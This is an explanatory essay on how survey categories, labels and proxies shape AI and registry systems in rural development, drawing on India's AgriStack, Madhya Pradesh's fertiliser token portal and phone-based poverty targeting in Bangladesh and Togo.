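# Outside categories in AI systems for rural development, and the participatory alternatives

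## What is a category in an AI system, and how does it get there?

A rural development programme is an effort to improve life in the countryside. It may subsidise seed and fertiliser, pay cash to poor families, insure herders against drought, build roads or send advisers to teach farming methods. Governments run many of these programmes, often with money from aid agencies and foundations, and charities and companies run others. Those in charge have to decide who qualifies and what help to give, and later judge whether it worked.

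Many programmes now use AI for part of that work. Digital farmer registries match people's records automatically across government databases. Poverty-prediction models estimate which households are poor from survey answers, phone records or satellite images. Satellite models estimate how badly drought has hit a district, and advisory chatbots answer farmers' questions by phone.

The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Transformation*, published in November 2025, contains 60 case studies of AI in farming and food. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that draw their answers from curated collections of farming documents. In August, the Indian news agency IANS (2026) reported World Bank findings from the Indian state of Telangana, where AI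 weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms while others saved as much as $560 each. AI in Indian farming remains largely confined to pilot projects, according to *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture* (Vedamurthy and Patil, 2026). Vedamurthy and Patil attribute this to weak data rather than the algorithms, and say the weak data hurts smallholders most, who work small plots mostly with family labour and make up 86% of India's farmers.

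Data can be weak because records are missing, or because complete, tidy records describe the wrong things. Four terms help explain the second problem. A category is a kind of thing that a system can record or predict, such as "farmer", "poor household" or "drought year". A schema is the list of fields in a dataset and the values each field may take. A label is the recorded answer that developers train a model to predict, and they usually test the model against labels too. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure.

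Labels are very often proxies. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a team that wants to find patients with great "healthcare need". Nobody can observe that need directly, so the team predicts the cost of the patients' care. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff and predicts sales figures instead.

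### Two sisters and a form

Suppose two sisters farm half a hectare together. Each cooks for her own children in her own kitchen and keeps her own money. They plant alternating rows of maize and beans in the same field. The elder looks after the maize and sells part of it, and the younger looks after the beans. In an ordinary year they harvest 500 kg of maize and 200 kg of beans. An enumerator, or door-to-door survey worker, visits them with a tablet form that has fields for "household", "main crop" and "yield". A ministry plans to train a model on the answers.

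Outside categories can enter that model at five points, and the sisters lose something at each: the statement of the problem, the unit of record, the permitted values, the label and the measure of success.

Someone defines the problem before anyone designs a form. Suppose the ministry has announced that it wants to raise maize yields. The sisters might have named a different problem, such as the hungry weeks before harvest or the price the trader pays, but by the time the enumerator arrives, their field is already a maize field with a disappointing yield. This can happen without anyone intending it. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team, following a project on car loans, and found that people negotiated how to turn a goal into a prediction task as they went along, partly according to which data they had, and rarely with the ethics of the choice in mind. A car-loan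 project is very different from a ministry of agriculture, but a ministry with twenty years of maize statistics and none on hunger before harvest will probably define its problem as maize yields.

Khene and Zaber (2025) argue in *Beyond digital rights* that aid donors have a similar habit. They imagine a donor who pays to remove the bias from an AI recruitment tool without asking whether anyone should use it in a fragile labour market. Sometimes a project does restate the problem. Frontier Tech Hub (2026), which has tested technology in poorer countries since 2017, describes a team in Pasig City, in the Philippines, that arrived with a plan to predict which clinic patients would drop out of care. Most staff at one clinic wrote their notes by hand, and the Wi-Fi kept failing. So the team built a way to flag missed appointments, and the clinics found 3,283 patients who needed regular treatment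 for conditions such as diabetes and had not come in for a year. The team took up the health workers' problem in place of its AI plan, partly because the data for that plan did not exist.

The unit of record is whatever gets one row in the table. On the ministry's form that is the household, and the sisters are two households if a household is a group of people who eat from the same pot, but one if it is a group who farm together. As one household they get one row, one named head and, where the programme hands out fertiliser by household, one bag. If they are two households and the software ties each plot to a single household, one sister is recorded as having a farm and the other as having no land.

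Choices like this change survey statistics. *Do household definitions matter in survey design* (Beaman and Dillon, 2012) describes an experiment in Mali that randomly varied which of four definitions a survey used. Adding conditions to the definition made households larger, though one would expect it to shrink them, and changed who was in them. Definitions that stressed eating or producing together raised the recorded totals for assets and consumption, but not the figures adjusted for the number of adults and children. A programme that ranked families by total assets could therefore pass over the sisters only because it had counted them together.

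The people who design surveys mostly understand this. In *Do household definitions matter*, Coast, Randall and Leone worry that analysts who later use the data may never read the definition, or may assume that a household produces and consumes as a unit. That assumption would be wrong for the sisters, who produce together but consume separately.

The "main crop" field takes one value from a list. When the enumerator picks maize, the dataset omits the beans and much of the younger sister's work. Mixed planting is common. *Methods of crop yield measurement on multi-cropped plots* (Wineman, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) uses a national household survey from Tanzania, where 64% of cultivated plots held more than one crop and only 21% of maize plots held nothing but maize. That survey has a better schema than the sisters' form, since farmers can list every crop and estimate how much of the plot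 each one covers. But the only permitted shares are a quarter, a half, three quarters and the whole. One row of maize to one row of beans also produces the same record as two rows of maize to one of beans.

The label here is yield, which is harvest divided by area, and on a mixed plot it is unclear which area to use. The sisters' 500 kg of maize could be divided by the whole half hectare or by half of it. Wineman and colleagues tried four rules on the same Tanzanian harvests, and the table adds the yield each rule would give for the sisters. Its third column shows the difference in yield associated with intercropping (growing crops together) after the researchers allowed for seed, fertiliser, soil and region.

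| Rule for the area under maize | Average maize yield in Tanzania (kg/ha) | Difference that goes with intercropping (kg/ha) | The sisters' maize yield (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plot | 1,067 | −239 | 1,000 |
| The share the farmer reports, overlaps included | 1,292 | −189 | 1,000 |
| The plot divided equally among its main crops | 1,992 | +264 | 2,000 |
| Reported shares, scaled down until they fit the plot | 1,865 | +210 | 2,000 |

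These are correlations from survey data, and the researchers do not regard any of the four rules as perfect, but the sign of the correlation depends on the rule. Planting beans among the maize looks like a mistake under the first two rules and like good practice under the other two. The choice of rule also determines whether maize or rice appears to yield more calories per hectare. Of 40 papers in leading agricultural economics journals that calculated yields from household surveys in poorer countries, 37 did not state which rule they used. If the ministry divides by the whole plot, the sisters' label is 1,000, and planting beans makes them look like bad farmers.

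Data scientists often know that their labels are makeshift. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15, all in education or healthcare, who weighed validity (whether a target captures what they care about) against simplicity, predictability, cost and how well the target would transfer to other settings. When a candidate target did badly on one of these, they might swap it for another. Predictability matters most here, because a field of pure maize is probably easier to identify from a satellite than a mixed one, which gives a team under pressure a reason to treat the mixed field as maize.

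The choice of rule also affects whether the programme appears to succeed. Suppose the sisters take its advice, give up the beans and harvest 600 kg of maize. By the whole-plot rule, their yield has risen from 1,000 to 1,200 kg per hectare, a gain of 20% that the ministry can report as a success. By the equal-division rule, it has fallen from 2,000 to 1,200. Neither figure counts the 200 kg of beans that their households no longer have.

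A model is usually judged by how closely its outputs match the labels. In 2017 Frontier Tech Hub's partners in Zanzibar trained a model to grade rural roads from drone images, using 1,200 km of road data from bump sensors, phones, cameras and human observers. It reached 73% accuracy at telling good roads from bad, and the Hub attributed all the errors to poor image quality. That explanation takes the grades as given. A road that is good for a truck may be no use to someone walking to market in the rains, and an accuracy figure cannot determine whose needs should define a good road.

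### Simplifying in order to govern

All of this predates computers. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) argued that governments have always had trouble seeing the people they govern. A premodern state knew very little about its subjects' wealth, land or even names. To tax and conscript them, it had to make society "legible", Scott's word for simple enough for a distant official to read, so it introduced permanent surnames, standard weights, population registers and land maps. He compares the results to abridged maps, which show only what interested the official. These maps also change what they describe. Once a tax office acts on a land register, the person named in it becomes the owner, whatever the village arrangement used to be. If the register has room for only one name per plot, a younger sister with a share in the land could lose a claim that all her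 neighbours recognise.

Scott credits simplification with making public-health measures and poor relief possible. A ministry can hardly send fertiliser to farmers it has never listed. But he worries about officials who trust the simplified picture and have the power to make the countryside match it. Between 1973 and 1976, Tanzania moved at least 5 million people into planned villages, largely as a development and welfare project, and Scott judges the result an economic and ecological failure.

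Scott's chapter on farming describes a case similar to the sisters' field. Colonial agronomists in West Africa saw several crops growing together, took this for backwardness and campaigned for single-crop planting. Later research found that the tall crops shelter the low ones, the soil stays covered, pests spread less easily, and a season that ruins one crop may spare another. Scott adds that different members of a family are likely to have different rights in each crop, which an entry like "main crop: maize" leaves out.

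Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. An ideal system would have consistent principles of sorting, boxes that never overlap, and a box for everything. They knew of no working system that met these conditions and doubted that one ever could. The ministry's form meets none of them. "Main crop" might mean the crop that covers the most land, earns the most money or feeds the most people. The sisters fit into one household and also into two. There is no box for maize with beans, except perhaps "other", the residual category for whatever the designers did not foresee.

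Bowker and Star argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They think this is unavoidable but still an ethical choice, so they ask who makes the categories and who may change them. Changing categories is slow and expensive. They conservatively estimate the cost of the United States government's 1997 decision to let people choose more than one race on its forms at several million dollars.

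### Why a model is harder to argue with than a form

On a paper form, the younger sister can see the category "main crop: maize", object to it, and perhaps persuade the enumerator to write "and beans" in the margin. The enumerator may refuse, but both of them can see what they are arguing about. Bowker and Star describe building inspectors who routinely overlook small departures from the code, and this kind of leniency makes a good deal of bureaucracy bearable.

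Now suppose the ministry's developers train a model on 10,000 such records to predict whole-plot maize yield from satellite images. They hold back some plots for testing, including the sisters'. The model predicts 980 kg per hectare for the sisters' field, only 2% below the label of 1,000. If 2,000 is the better figure, the prediction is about half what it should be. The test score doesn't measure this error, because the test labels come from the same form and rule as the training labels.

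Passi and Barocas make the general point with arrest records, which developers of policing models use as a proxy for crime even though arrests give a racially biased picture of it. When training and test data have the same faults, they write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". Bringing the model's predictions closer to the labels improves its score but also makes it reproduce the ministry's error more faithfully.

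They put this a little too strongly. The score alone cannot reveal a bad label, but someone with the raw data can find one by weighing the harvest on a sample of plots or by recalculating the labels under another rule, which is roughly what Wineman and colleagues did. The labels might also be easy to fix. Dividing each plot equally among its crops gave them much the same results as the more elaborate scaling rule, and it requires little more than a list of the crops on each plot.

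The sisters, though, do not have the raw data and may not know that a model exists. Correcting their own row would not change the other 9,999 rows or the rule behind the labels. If they complain that the model underrates their field, an official can sincerely reply that he has checked and the model was off by only 2% on their field.

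## Who counts as a farmer in a digital registry?

The sisters and their ministry are invented, but India's agriculture ministry is building AgriStack, a set of linked databases that officials increasingly use to decide who gets help as a farmer. The ministry told India's Parliament in February 2026 that AgriStack consists of three registries, which state governments create and maintain. The first lists farmers, the second holds village maps with coordinates for each plot, and the third records the crop grown on each plot each season.

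To enter the first registry, a person needs an Aadhaar number (India's biometric identity number) and an entry in the land records that the state's revenue officials keep. Mhamunkar (2026), in *Maharashtra Ranks Second In India Under AgriStack Scheme*, describes the Farmer ID as a link between the two. Uttar Pradesh is arranging to use land records for updates too, changing its registry whenever the official record of rights in land changes, according to Prokerala's *Yogi Government's Digital Agriculture Mission gains momentum in Uttar Pradesh* (2026).

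The number of farmer IDs rose from 84 million in February 2026 to 116.4 million on 30 November, passing the government's March 2027 target of 110 million. The November figure comes from an official factsheet summarised in IANS's *India creates 11.64 crore farmer IDs ahead of target under AgriStack* (2026). For the crop registry, surveyors record each plot's crop on a phone in what the government calls the Digital Crop Survey. According to the factsheet, the latest round covered 369 million plots in 676 districts and took place in the winter season of 2026–27. That season is probably a mistake, since it was still under way.

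Officials now use these records for crop insurance, farm credit, disaster relief and government purchases at the minimum support price, a guaranteed price for certain crops. Because so much depends on having a Farmer ID, farmers have little real freedom to refuse one.

Very little of this is AI in the usual sense. The registries are ordinary databases, and the automated step is matching, in which software links the person with a given Aadhaar number to a person named in a land record. Matching can fail because a name is misspelt or because the land is still recorded under a grandfather who died decades ago.

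Trained models are in use or planned alongside the registries. IANS's *AI booster for agriculture* lists three AI-enabled tools for crop insurance: YES-TECH, which estimates yields partly from satellite data; CROPIC, which uses photographs of crops; and a WhatsApp chatbot. The 2026–27 national budget proposed a multilingual AI assistant that would draw on AgriStack. As of September, Uttar Pradesh was still only planning to use AI to prepare production scenarios.

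AI will probably matter most in the crop survey. The government expects the survey to improve satellite mapping of crops and so reduce the need for field visits. The surveyors' entries would then serve as labels for the maps, and anything the survey form has no place for would be missing from the maps too.

### From farmer to recorded landholder

In February 2025, when the registry held 20.5 million people, members of parliament asked how the programme would include women farmers, sharecroppers and people who hold land informally. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare replied in *Digital Agriculture Mission* (2025) that the registry covers all landholding farmers, including women. The software can also register tenants, but each state decides whether to use that option.

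Suppose a man who moved to Indore still owns a hectare in his home village. He rents it to a neighbour for a fixed sum under a spoken agreement. The neighbour drives a lorry for much of the season, so his wife does most of the sowing, weeding and harvesting. The owner has a Farmer ID, the map shows the plot in the right place, and the surveyor correctly records the crop as wheat. Every entry in the three registries is correct, but the couple who grow the wheat might appear in none of them.

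The owner can claim nearly everything. The central government's main cash payment, 6,000 rupees a year, goes to families with farmland in their own name, so he receives it. If hail flattens the wheat and the state pays relief according to the registry, he receives that too, and the couple who lost the crop recover only what he chooses to give them.

On paper, tenants are eligible for the national crop insurance scheme and the Kisan Credit Card, the main form of subsidised farm loan. But insurers ask for a lease document or a certificate of sowing, and a tenant with a spoken lease has neither. Where the state uses Farmer IDs to buy crops at the support price, the tenant may have to sell in the owner's name and then get the money back from the owner.

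A tenant farmer's wife has the weakest claim to a place in the registry. Even if the state enrolled tenants, the new entry would probably be in her husband's name, because the lease is his. The official count of women farmers also misses her. IMPRI's *Digital Agriculture Mission 2024* reports that women hold 19.3 million of the 76.3 million Farmer IDs issued by late November 2025, about a quarter. Because the registry lists landholders, most of these women have land in their names. A landowner's sister who inherited a share but never worked in the fields would count as a woman farmer.

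A quarter is still well above the share in India's Agriculture Census of 2015–16, which attributed about 14% of farm holdings to women. The gap may arise because the census assigns each holding to one operator, whereas several people can hold recorded shares in the same land and each can have an ID.

Tenants are common. In a national sample survey from 2018–19, about 17% of farm holdings included leased land. The true share is probably higher, because several states restrict leasing, which gives landlords and tenants a reason not to report it.

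Ramachandran (2026), in *Digitisation rush*, an article for the Indian environment magazine Down To Earth, points out that the customary rights of Adivasi (indigenous) farmers often fit poorly into revenue records. A 2006 law lets forest-dwelling families obtain titles to land they already cultivate, but where a village holds a right in common, there is no single owner to match with one Aadhaar number. The November factsheet, as IANS reports it, gives only a total for Farmer IDs and does not count tenants or customary holders separately.

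Fertiliser sales provide a rough check on the total. The government's sales system has more than 140 million Aadhaar-linked buyers, according to The Pioneer's *Govt expands digital fertiliser tracking system to link farmers* (2026). Only 116 million Farmer IDs exist, so at least 24 million buyers don't have one. Not all of these buyers are excluded farmers, since one family may send different members to the shop over the years, some landholders have yet to register, and some buyers don't farm. But they must include some tenants. When the fertiliser department tried to match its buyers to land records, it found gaps in the land and crop data.

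### What the government gets from it

After crop losses in the 2025 monsoon season, Maharashtra used AgriStack to pay more than 140 billion rupees to 8.9 million farmers within five days. The payments averaged about 15,700 rupees per farmer and arrived in time to buy seed for the next sowing. Chhattisgarh used Farmer IDs and the crop survey to buy rice from over 3.2 million farmers in one season. According to the factsheet, the change made registration easier and payment more timely.

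These figures come from the government and include no comparison with how long the same payments took before. They also count payments made, so a payment to the man in Indore for his tenant's ruined wheat would appear as a success in the Maharashtra total.

Digital sales records could plausibly reduce fraud, but the effect is so far mostly unmeasured. Subsidies cover nearly 90% of the cost of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, so people can profit by buying it as farmers and reselling it to a factory or across a border. The Economic Times' *From queues to QR codes* quotes Rahul Mirchandani, the chairman of a fertiliser company, who thinks that a digital record of each sale makes this much harder but acknowledges that data on the impact are not yet available.

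In the same article, the economist Ashok Gulati regards purchase limits and tokens as second best. He would deregulate fertiliser prices and pay farmers a fixed sum per hectare to spend as they like. That might well end the smuggling, but if officials use the land record to decide whom to pay, the money will go to the owner and the tenant will still be left out.

### Fertiliser by token in Madhya Pradesh

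Madhya Pradesh uses the registry to allocate subsidised fertiliser, which farmers need at short notice. On 1 April 2026, after a pilot in three districts, it extended its e-VIKAS portal to the whole state. To buy the fertiliser, a farmer enters a Farmer ID and a one-time password sent by phone, and receives a token to show at a shop. Free Press Journal's *MP Farmers To Receive Fertiliser Based On Land & Crop Requirements* (2026) reports that the token is valid for three days. The amount depends on the recorded land and crop, with a ceiling of 50 bags a month. The portal calculates it by multiplying hectares by a recommended dose, without a learned model.

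In May the state's agriculture secretary, Nishant Warwade, said in an interview in The Economic Times (*e-Vikas is driving behavioural shift towards need-based fertiliser use among farmers*) that 1.3 million farmers had used the portal and that long queues had almost disappeared. He said the recommended amounts were advisory and that fewer than 5% of farmers had come back for more. The reporter had travelled at his department's invitation. Still, the newspaper's other article describes a farmer in Vidisha district who used to queue for three or four bags and could now buy 30 or 40 at once.

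Other farmers fared worse. Veer Singh, who grows wheat and soybean near Bhopal, told the same newspaper that his allocation was less than his crops needed, and that he struggled to get fertiliser for cattle fodder because fodder was not a registered crop. Free Press Journal's *Farmers Struggle For E-Tokens As Fertiliser Demand Surges In Pansemal* (2026) reports that by late June, farmers in the town of Pansemal were struggling to get tokens while officials described stocks as adequate.

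In late July thousands of farmers marched to within about a kilometre of the chief minister's house. They wanted the state to buy their whole summer crop of green gram at the support price and to end the e-token system. On 29 July the government suspended the system until a committee could examine the complaints. The Pioneer's *MP: Farmers end strike* (2026) describes the settlement, and The Hitavada's *State's PROCUREMENT CAP leaves farmers unimpressed despite relief on e-tokens* (2026) attributes the suspension to frequent server crashes.

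The portal was back within three weeks. The committee had taken suggestions from farmers' organisations and fertiliser sellers. The Hindi newspaper Navabharat (2026) reports that farmers could now ask for more than the recommended dose at the first attempt, and could choose a reason from a menu instead of writing a 50-word justification. Revenue officials had to approve, within 48 hours, repeat requests made after crop damage or another emergency. The state also began a drive to create a Farmer ID for every farmer. How much the drive helps tenants depends on whether the state uses the software's tenant option.

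*Digitisation rush* (Shagun, 2026), a report in Down To Earth, describes an October morning at a public computer kiosk in Hiran Kheda, a village in Narmadapuram district, where farmers were trying to use the relaunched portal. About a dozen were waiting at 9:45. The operator opened the portal in four browser tabs and got the first token at 10:50. The server kept freezing, or the stock ran out within minutes. Sowing was still some 20 days away, but the farmers had come early because they remembered the previous season.

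Ram Bharose Damle, who is 70 and farms one acre, had come five days in a row and spent about two hours each day. He said the portal worked for perhaps 30 minutes a day, sometimes only five or ten, and that the password often failed on the first try. When he got through, the portal directed him to a collection point 35 to 40 km away for a single 50 kg bag costing 1,350 rupees.

Damle has a tiny farm and went to a lot of trouble for one bag of fertiliser. But his status as a farmer doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since he got as far as collecting a token. He ran into an unreliable server, then an unreliable password, then a shop too far away. More computing capacity would help with the server but do little for the passwords, which depend on the Aadhaar system and the mobile network. An official in Vidisha told The Economic Times that an outage in either can stop them. The distance to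 the shop depends on where the state puts its fertiliser.

Veer Singh would be short of fertiliser for his fodder even if the portal never crashed, because his problem comes from the list of crops. The tenant's problem comes from the definition of a farmer.

The tenant can try the ordinary route with the owner's Farmer ID, but the owner, who is in Indore, has to answer the phone and read out the password in time. Otherwise, he can use the exception route. Warwade said that the design allows for tenants, absent owners, tribal landholders and disputed land. A farmer without an ID applies through the portal, a revenue officer checks the claim, usually within 24 hours, and the farmer then receives a token.

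This is a serious provision, and it suggests that officials foresaw the problem, but it has two weak points. First, the land record names the owner and the lease is only spoken, so the officer must take somebody's word, and the owner may prefer to deny that he lets the land. Second, the application for the exception begins on the same portal, so on a morning like Damle's it is blocked too.

Server failures are also much easier to notice than the exclusion of people who have no ID. They leave a dozen angry people waiting in one room, and in July they helped to put thousands on the road to Bhopal. The tenant's wife has no ID and no token, so she won't be in the queue when a reporter counts it.

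The server complaints continued after the relaunch. On 7 November Kamal Nath, a former chief minister now in opposition, attacked the government over them, according to Deshbandhu (2026), another Hindi newspaper. He has an obvious political interest in doing so, but Shagun's account from October supports him. Still, the portal handles a lot of fertiliser. By the end of November, Jabalpur district alone had booked 287,000 tokens and distributed 95,049 tonnes, according to Kumar (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia.

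Other states will soon face the same choices. The central government is phasing in its own booking system, in which farmers also book with an AgriStack-based ID after officials verify their land and ownership details.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Ramachandran makes several proposals for AgriStack. Three of them bear directly on the plot with the owner in Indore.

He wants the government to keep separate records of who a person is, what rights they have in land, who is cultivating it this season, and who qualifies for a particular benefit. At present one ID serves most of these purposes. The land-right record would name the owner, and the cultivation record would name the couple who farm the land, if the schema allows two names. Hail relief could then go to the people in the cultivation record, and a loan for digging a well could go to the holder of the land right. Crop surveyors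 already visit hundreds of millions of plots, so they could ask who planted the crop at each one.

Honest answers about who farms the land are hard to get because owners fear that a written tenancy will one day become a claim to the land, and governments have in the past given tenants such claims. Andhra Pradesh tried to address this fear with a 2019 law that offered tenants an 11-month cultivator's card carrying no right to the land. The card required the owner's signature, and many tenants went without one because their owners would not sign. A cultivation record would therefore need some other witness, such as neighbours or the village assembly, and tenants whose landlords object would need some protection. Of the three remedies, this one would help the couple most, but it is also the hardest to carry out because it takes much more than adding a field to a database.

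Ramachandran's second proposal is a non-denial rule. When registration, authentication or a correction fails, an eligible farmer should have another way to get the benefit, and officials should verify an unresolved record before they refuse anyone. Madhya Pradesh says it follows a similar rule for fertiliser, and Warwade said the state cannot deny it to a farmer for lack of data or an ID. Chhattisgarh is starting a token system that accepts either Aadhaar or AgriStack registration, which gives people outside the registry another way to get fertiliser (Kumar, 2026, *CG में अब टोकन से मिलेगी खाद*).

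The rule suits fertiliser well. Damle pays for his bag, and if an official wrongly lets someone buy one, the public loses the subsidy on 50 kg. A farmer who gets no fertiliser at sowing time may lose much of a harvest. The rule is harder to apply to relief money, because the owner and the tenant may both claim the same 15,700 rupees, and a state that pays both while it investigates could double its bill. It could first pay whoever planted the crop and settle the rest later, but it would again need a cultivation record to know who that was.

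The rule's wording also leaves a gap. It protects "eligible farmers", so if a scheme defines a farmer as someone with land in the records, an official can turn a tenant away without breaking the rule. For the rule to protect tenants, the state first has to change the definition. It also has to provide a route that works without the portal, perhaps a paper form at the cooperative society, or the rule will fail whenever the server is down.

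The third proposal is to publish exclusions alongside enrolments: unresolved errors, the time officials take to resolve them, and how often appeals overturn decisions. Uttar Pradesh already publishes a little of this. In September it had registered 25.1 million farmers, 86.88% of the central government's target, and reported that about 3.79 million were still unregistered. Three districts had reached 100%.

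A district at 100% has met its target for the number of farmers registered. If the target came from a list of landholders, a tenant would be missing from both the target and the registry, so the published gap between them would not include him. Counts of errors and appeals would also miss his wife, who has no record that could be wrong and no refusal to appeal. These counts would still have been useful in Madhya Pradesh, where weekly figures for failed passwords and abandoned bookings might have warned the government well before July.

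To find people who were never on the registry, a survey has to start from the land. Officials or, better, an outside body could draw a few hundred plots at random from the crop survey, visit them in the growing season, and ask the people in the field and their neighbours who planted the crop, who paid for the seed and who would bear the loss if it failed. They could then check whose Farmer ID is linked to each plot. The ministry already has the plot numbers and the surveyors. The survey would give an estimate of exclusion error (the share of intended beneficiaries a programme misses) that does not depend on the registry's definition of a farmer.

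## Who counts as poor when an algorithm chooses?

AgriStack gives benefits according to land records. Programmes that give cash to the poor have a harder job, because few villagers in low-income countries have a payslip or tax return to show their income. A family may live on its own maize, a few days of paid weeding and money from a cousin in the city, and no office records any of it. So officials estimate how poor each household is, rank the households, and pay the poorest first until the money runs out. Economists call this targeting.

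*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which a quarter of targeted social protection programmes in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. The paper tests three targeting methods on the same households in southern Bangladesh: a proxy means test, a prediction from phone records, and a village meeting.

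### Three ways to rank a village

The proxy means test and the phone method use the same label, consumption per person. To measure it, survey workers visit a sample of households, ask what each one ate and spent, and divide the total value by the number of people in the household. These interviews cost roughly $10 a household in Bangladesh and $50 to $500 in other countries, so a programme can interview a few thousand households but has to estimate consumption for everyone else.

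A proxy means test estimates a household's consumption from things a visitor can check. A statistician takes a sample of households, relates their consumption to traits such as the roof, the number of rooms, the animals and the number of children, and calculates a weight for each trait. Survey workers then visit every household in the programme area with a short form, and a computer applies the weights. Suppose the formula starts at $6.50 a day per person, takes a tenth off the running total for each child and adds a quarter for a cement roof. A family with four children gets an estimate of $5.33 under a cement roof and $4.26 under a tin one. These weights are invented, but the Bangladesh formula worked in much the same way with 45 traits.

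A formula that judges poverty partly by housing can miss a loss of income, because the house stays the same. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a family that has become poor because one member is too ill to work. If the family has a large house, the formula may still class it as not poor.

The phone method replaces the visit with data that phone companies already hold. In Bangladesh, the four operators turned five months of records from consenting households into 1,578 statistics per phone number, covering how often people called, how many different numbers they were in touch with, how much credit they bought at a time, how much mobile data they used and which phone masts they passed. The researchers then trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict consumption per person from them. Even the best single statistic, the average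 top-up amount, had a correlation of only 0.19 with consumption. For the quarter of households that gave several numbers, the researchers used the phone of the most senior member, so one person's phone use represented the whole household.

Community-based targeting asks community members to rank households instead of using a formula or a consumption survey. A facilitator writes each household's name on a card and hangs a string across the room, with one end for the richest households and the other for the poorest. The facilitator holds up two cards, asks which household is better off, pins them in that order, and then places each further card by comparing it with those already there. The households at the poor end get the money. In Bangladesh, the organisers followed a procedure that BRAC, a large charity there, uses for its own programmes. They invited 12 to 25 people from each neighbourhood,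 including women, students, farmers and labourers, and asked them to rank households by "socio-economic status", without telling them that this meant consumption.

### The same households, ranked three times

The Bangladesh study took place in Cox's Bazar, a district that hosts large numbers of Rohingya refugees. In early 2023 the researchers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages. They interviewed 5,006 of these households, in 180 neighbourhoods, about consumption, and later held ranking meetings in the same neighbourhoods. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, used the phone method to choose 22,000 households and paid each about $300.

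The budget covered 21% of households, so the researchers counted the poorest 21% by consumption as truly poor. This put the cut-off at $4.03 a day after adjustment for local prices, above the higher of the two official poverty lines for rural Bangladesh, which was $3.40.

The researchers scored each method mainly by recall and rank correlation. Recall is the share of truly poor households that a method selects, so a recall of 52% means an exclusion error of 48%. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same households agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The researchers trained the two methods that learn from data on three quarters of the surveyed households, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits.

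The table turns their results into people. It imagines 1,000 typical households, 210 of them truly poor, and a programme that can pay 210.

| Method | Rank correlation with consumption | Recall | Poor households reached, out of 210 | Cost of adding one household to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.65 | 52% | 109 | $1.25 |
| Phone records | 0.23 | 32% | 67 | almost nothing |
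| Village meeting | 0.15 | 26% | 55 | $2.33 |
| Lottery | 0.00 | 21% | 44 | nothing |

Every method here selects 210 households for a grant, so whenever one misses a poor household, a better-off household gets the grant instead. Even the proxy means test misses 101 poor households. The meeting reaches only about 11 more poor households than a lottery would.

Some of these gaps depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. They say their proxy means test is close to a best case, because they fitted it with machine learning and let it use any trait that helped, including ones that people could easily fake. Many real formulas are cruder. The data were also fresh, whereas governments typically repeat such surveys only every few years, and some of the same researchers have estimated in related work that accuracy falls by about 9 percentage points for each year the data age. The meeting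 was at a disadvantage because villagers ranked households within their own neighbourhood, while the main test compared households across all three sub-districts. Even if villagers ranked their neighbours correctly, a poor household in a rich neighbourhood and a rich one in a poor neighbourhood could end up in the wrong order.

Aiken and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each method found the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood. The proxy means test found 43% of them, the phone method 28% and the meeting 26%. The proxy means test still does much better than the other two, but the phone method's advantage over the meeting nearly disappears, and both do only slightly better than chance.

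### When a less accurate method is worth using

Visiting every household uses up money that could have gone into grants. Out of a $5 million budget, screening 100,000 households with the proxy means test would have cost $177,900 and left $229 for each of 21,000 recipients. The phone method would have cost $46,600, the price of the consumption survey that both methods need, and left $236 each.

To decide whether $7 extra per grant makes up for a worse list, the researchers needed a way to value money in different hands. They used a standard formula in which a household's well-being is

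u(c) = c^(1−σ) / (1−σ), with σ = 3,

where c is consumption per person. Under this formula, an extra dollar for a household living on $2 a day is worth eight times as much as an extra dollar for one living on $4. They then added up the gains for all households and compared them with the gains from a perfect list that cost nothing to make. In Bangladesh the proxy means test achieved 58.5% of that ideal, phone records 45.1%, the meeting 38.8% and a lottery 32.6%.

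The result can reverse when the same money has to cover more people. The Bangladesh programme had about $50 for every household it screened. With less than $4, the phone method would have been better, because visits would have used too much of the budget. Visits in Bangladesh were also unusually cheap. At $4 a visit, the median in published studies, the phone method is better for any budget below $15 per household screened. The researchers applied thresholds like these to the social assistance budgets of 95 countries. The proxy means test was better for 66 countries on both the Bangladeshi and the Togolese figures, and the phone method was better for 10. For the other 19, the better method depended on which country's figures they used.

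The Togolese figures come from Novissi, an emergency cash programme that Togo's government launched in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. Novissi first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it found through the voter roll. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the two-step method used for the countryside. Wealth estimates from satellite images were used to identify the 100 poorest cantons (small districts), and a model then used phone data to identify the poorest subscribers within them. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports in its summary *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* that this phase enrolled about 138,500 people.

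The phone method missed 53% of the poorest people in those cantons. The alternatives available to the government at the time, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas, missed between 59% and 78%, so in an emergency without a register, the phone model was an improvement.

In that test, though, "poorest" meant having the lowest scores on a proxy means test. The researchers could not ask about consumption in a phone interview, so they used these scores as the true answer, both to train the phone model and to check it. The scores explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. The phone model in Togo's rural programme therefore predicted a formula's estimate of what people consume, and consumption is itself a proxy for how well they live.

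To assess targeting for a nationwide programme, the researchers used a 2018–19 survey that measured consumption. The phone method missed 50% of the poorest people, compared with 37% for a proxy means test. Giving the money to agricultural workers, the poorest occupational group, would have missed 48%. That rule would again require deciding who counts as a farmer. When the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the share of the phone method's recipients who were truly poor dropped by 10 to 14%.

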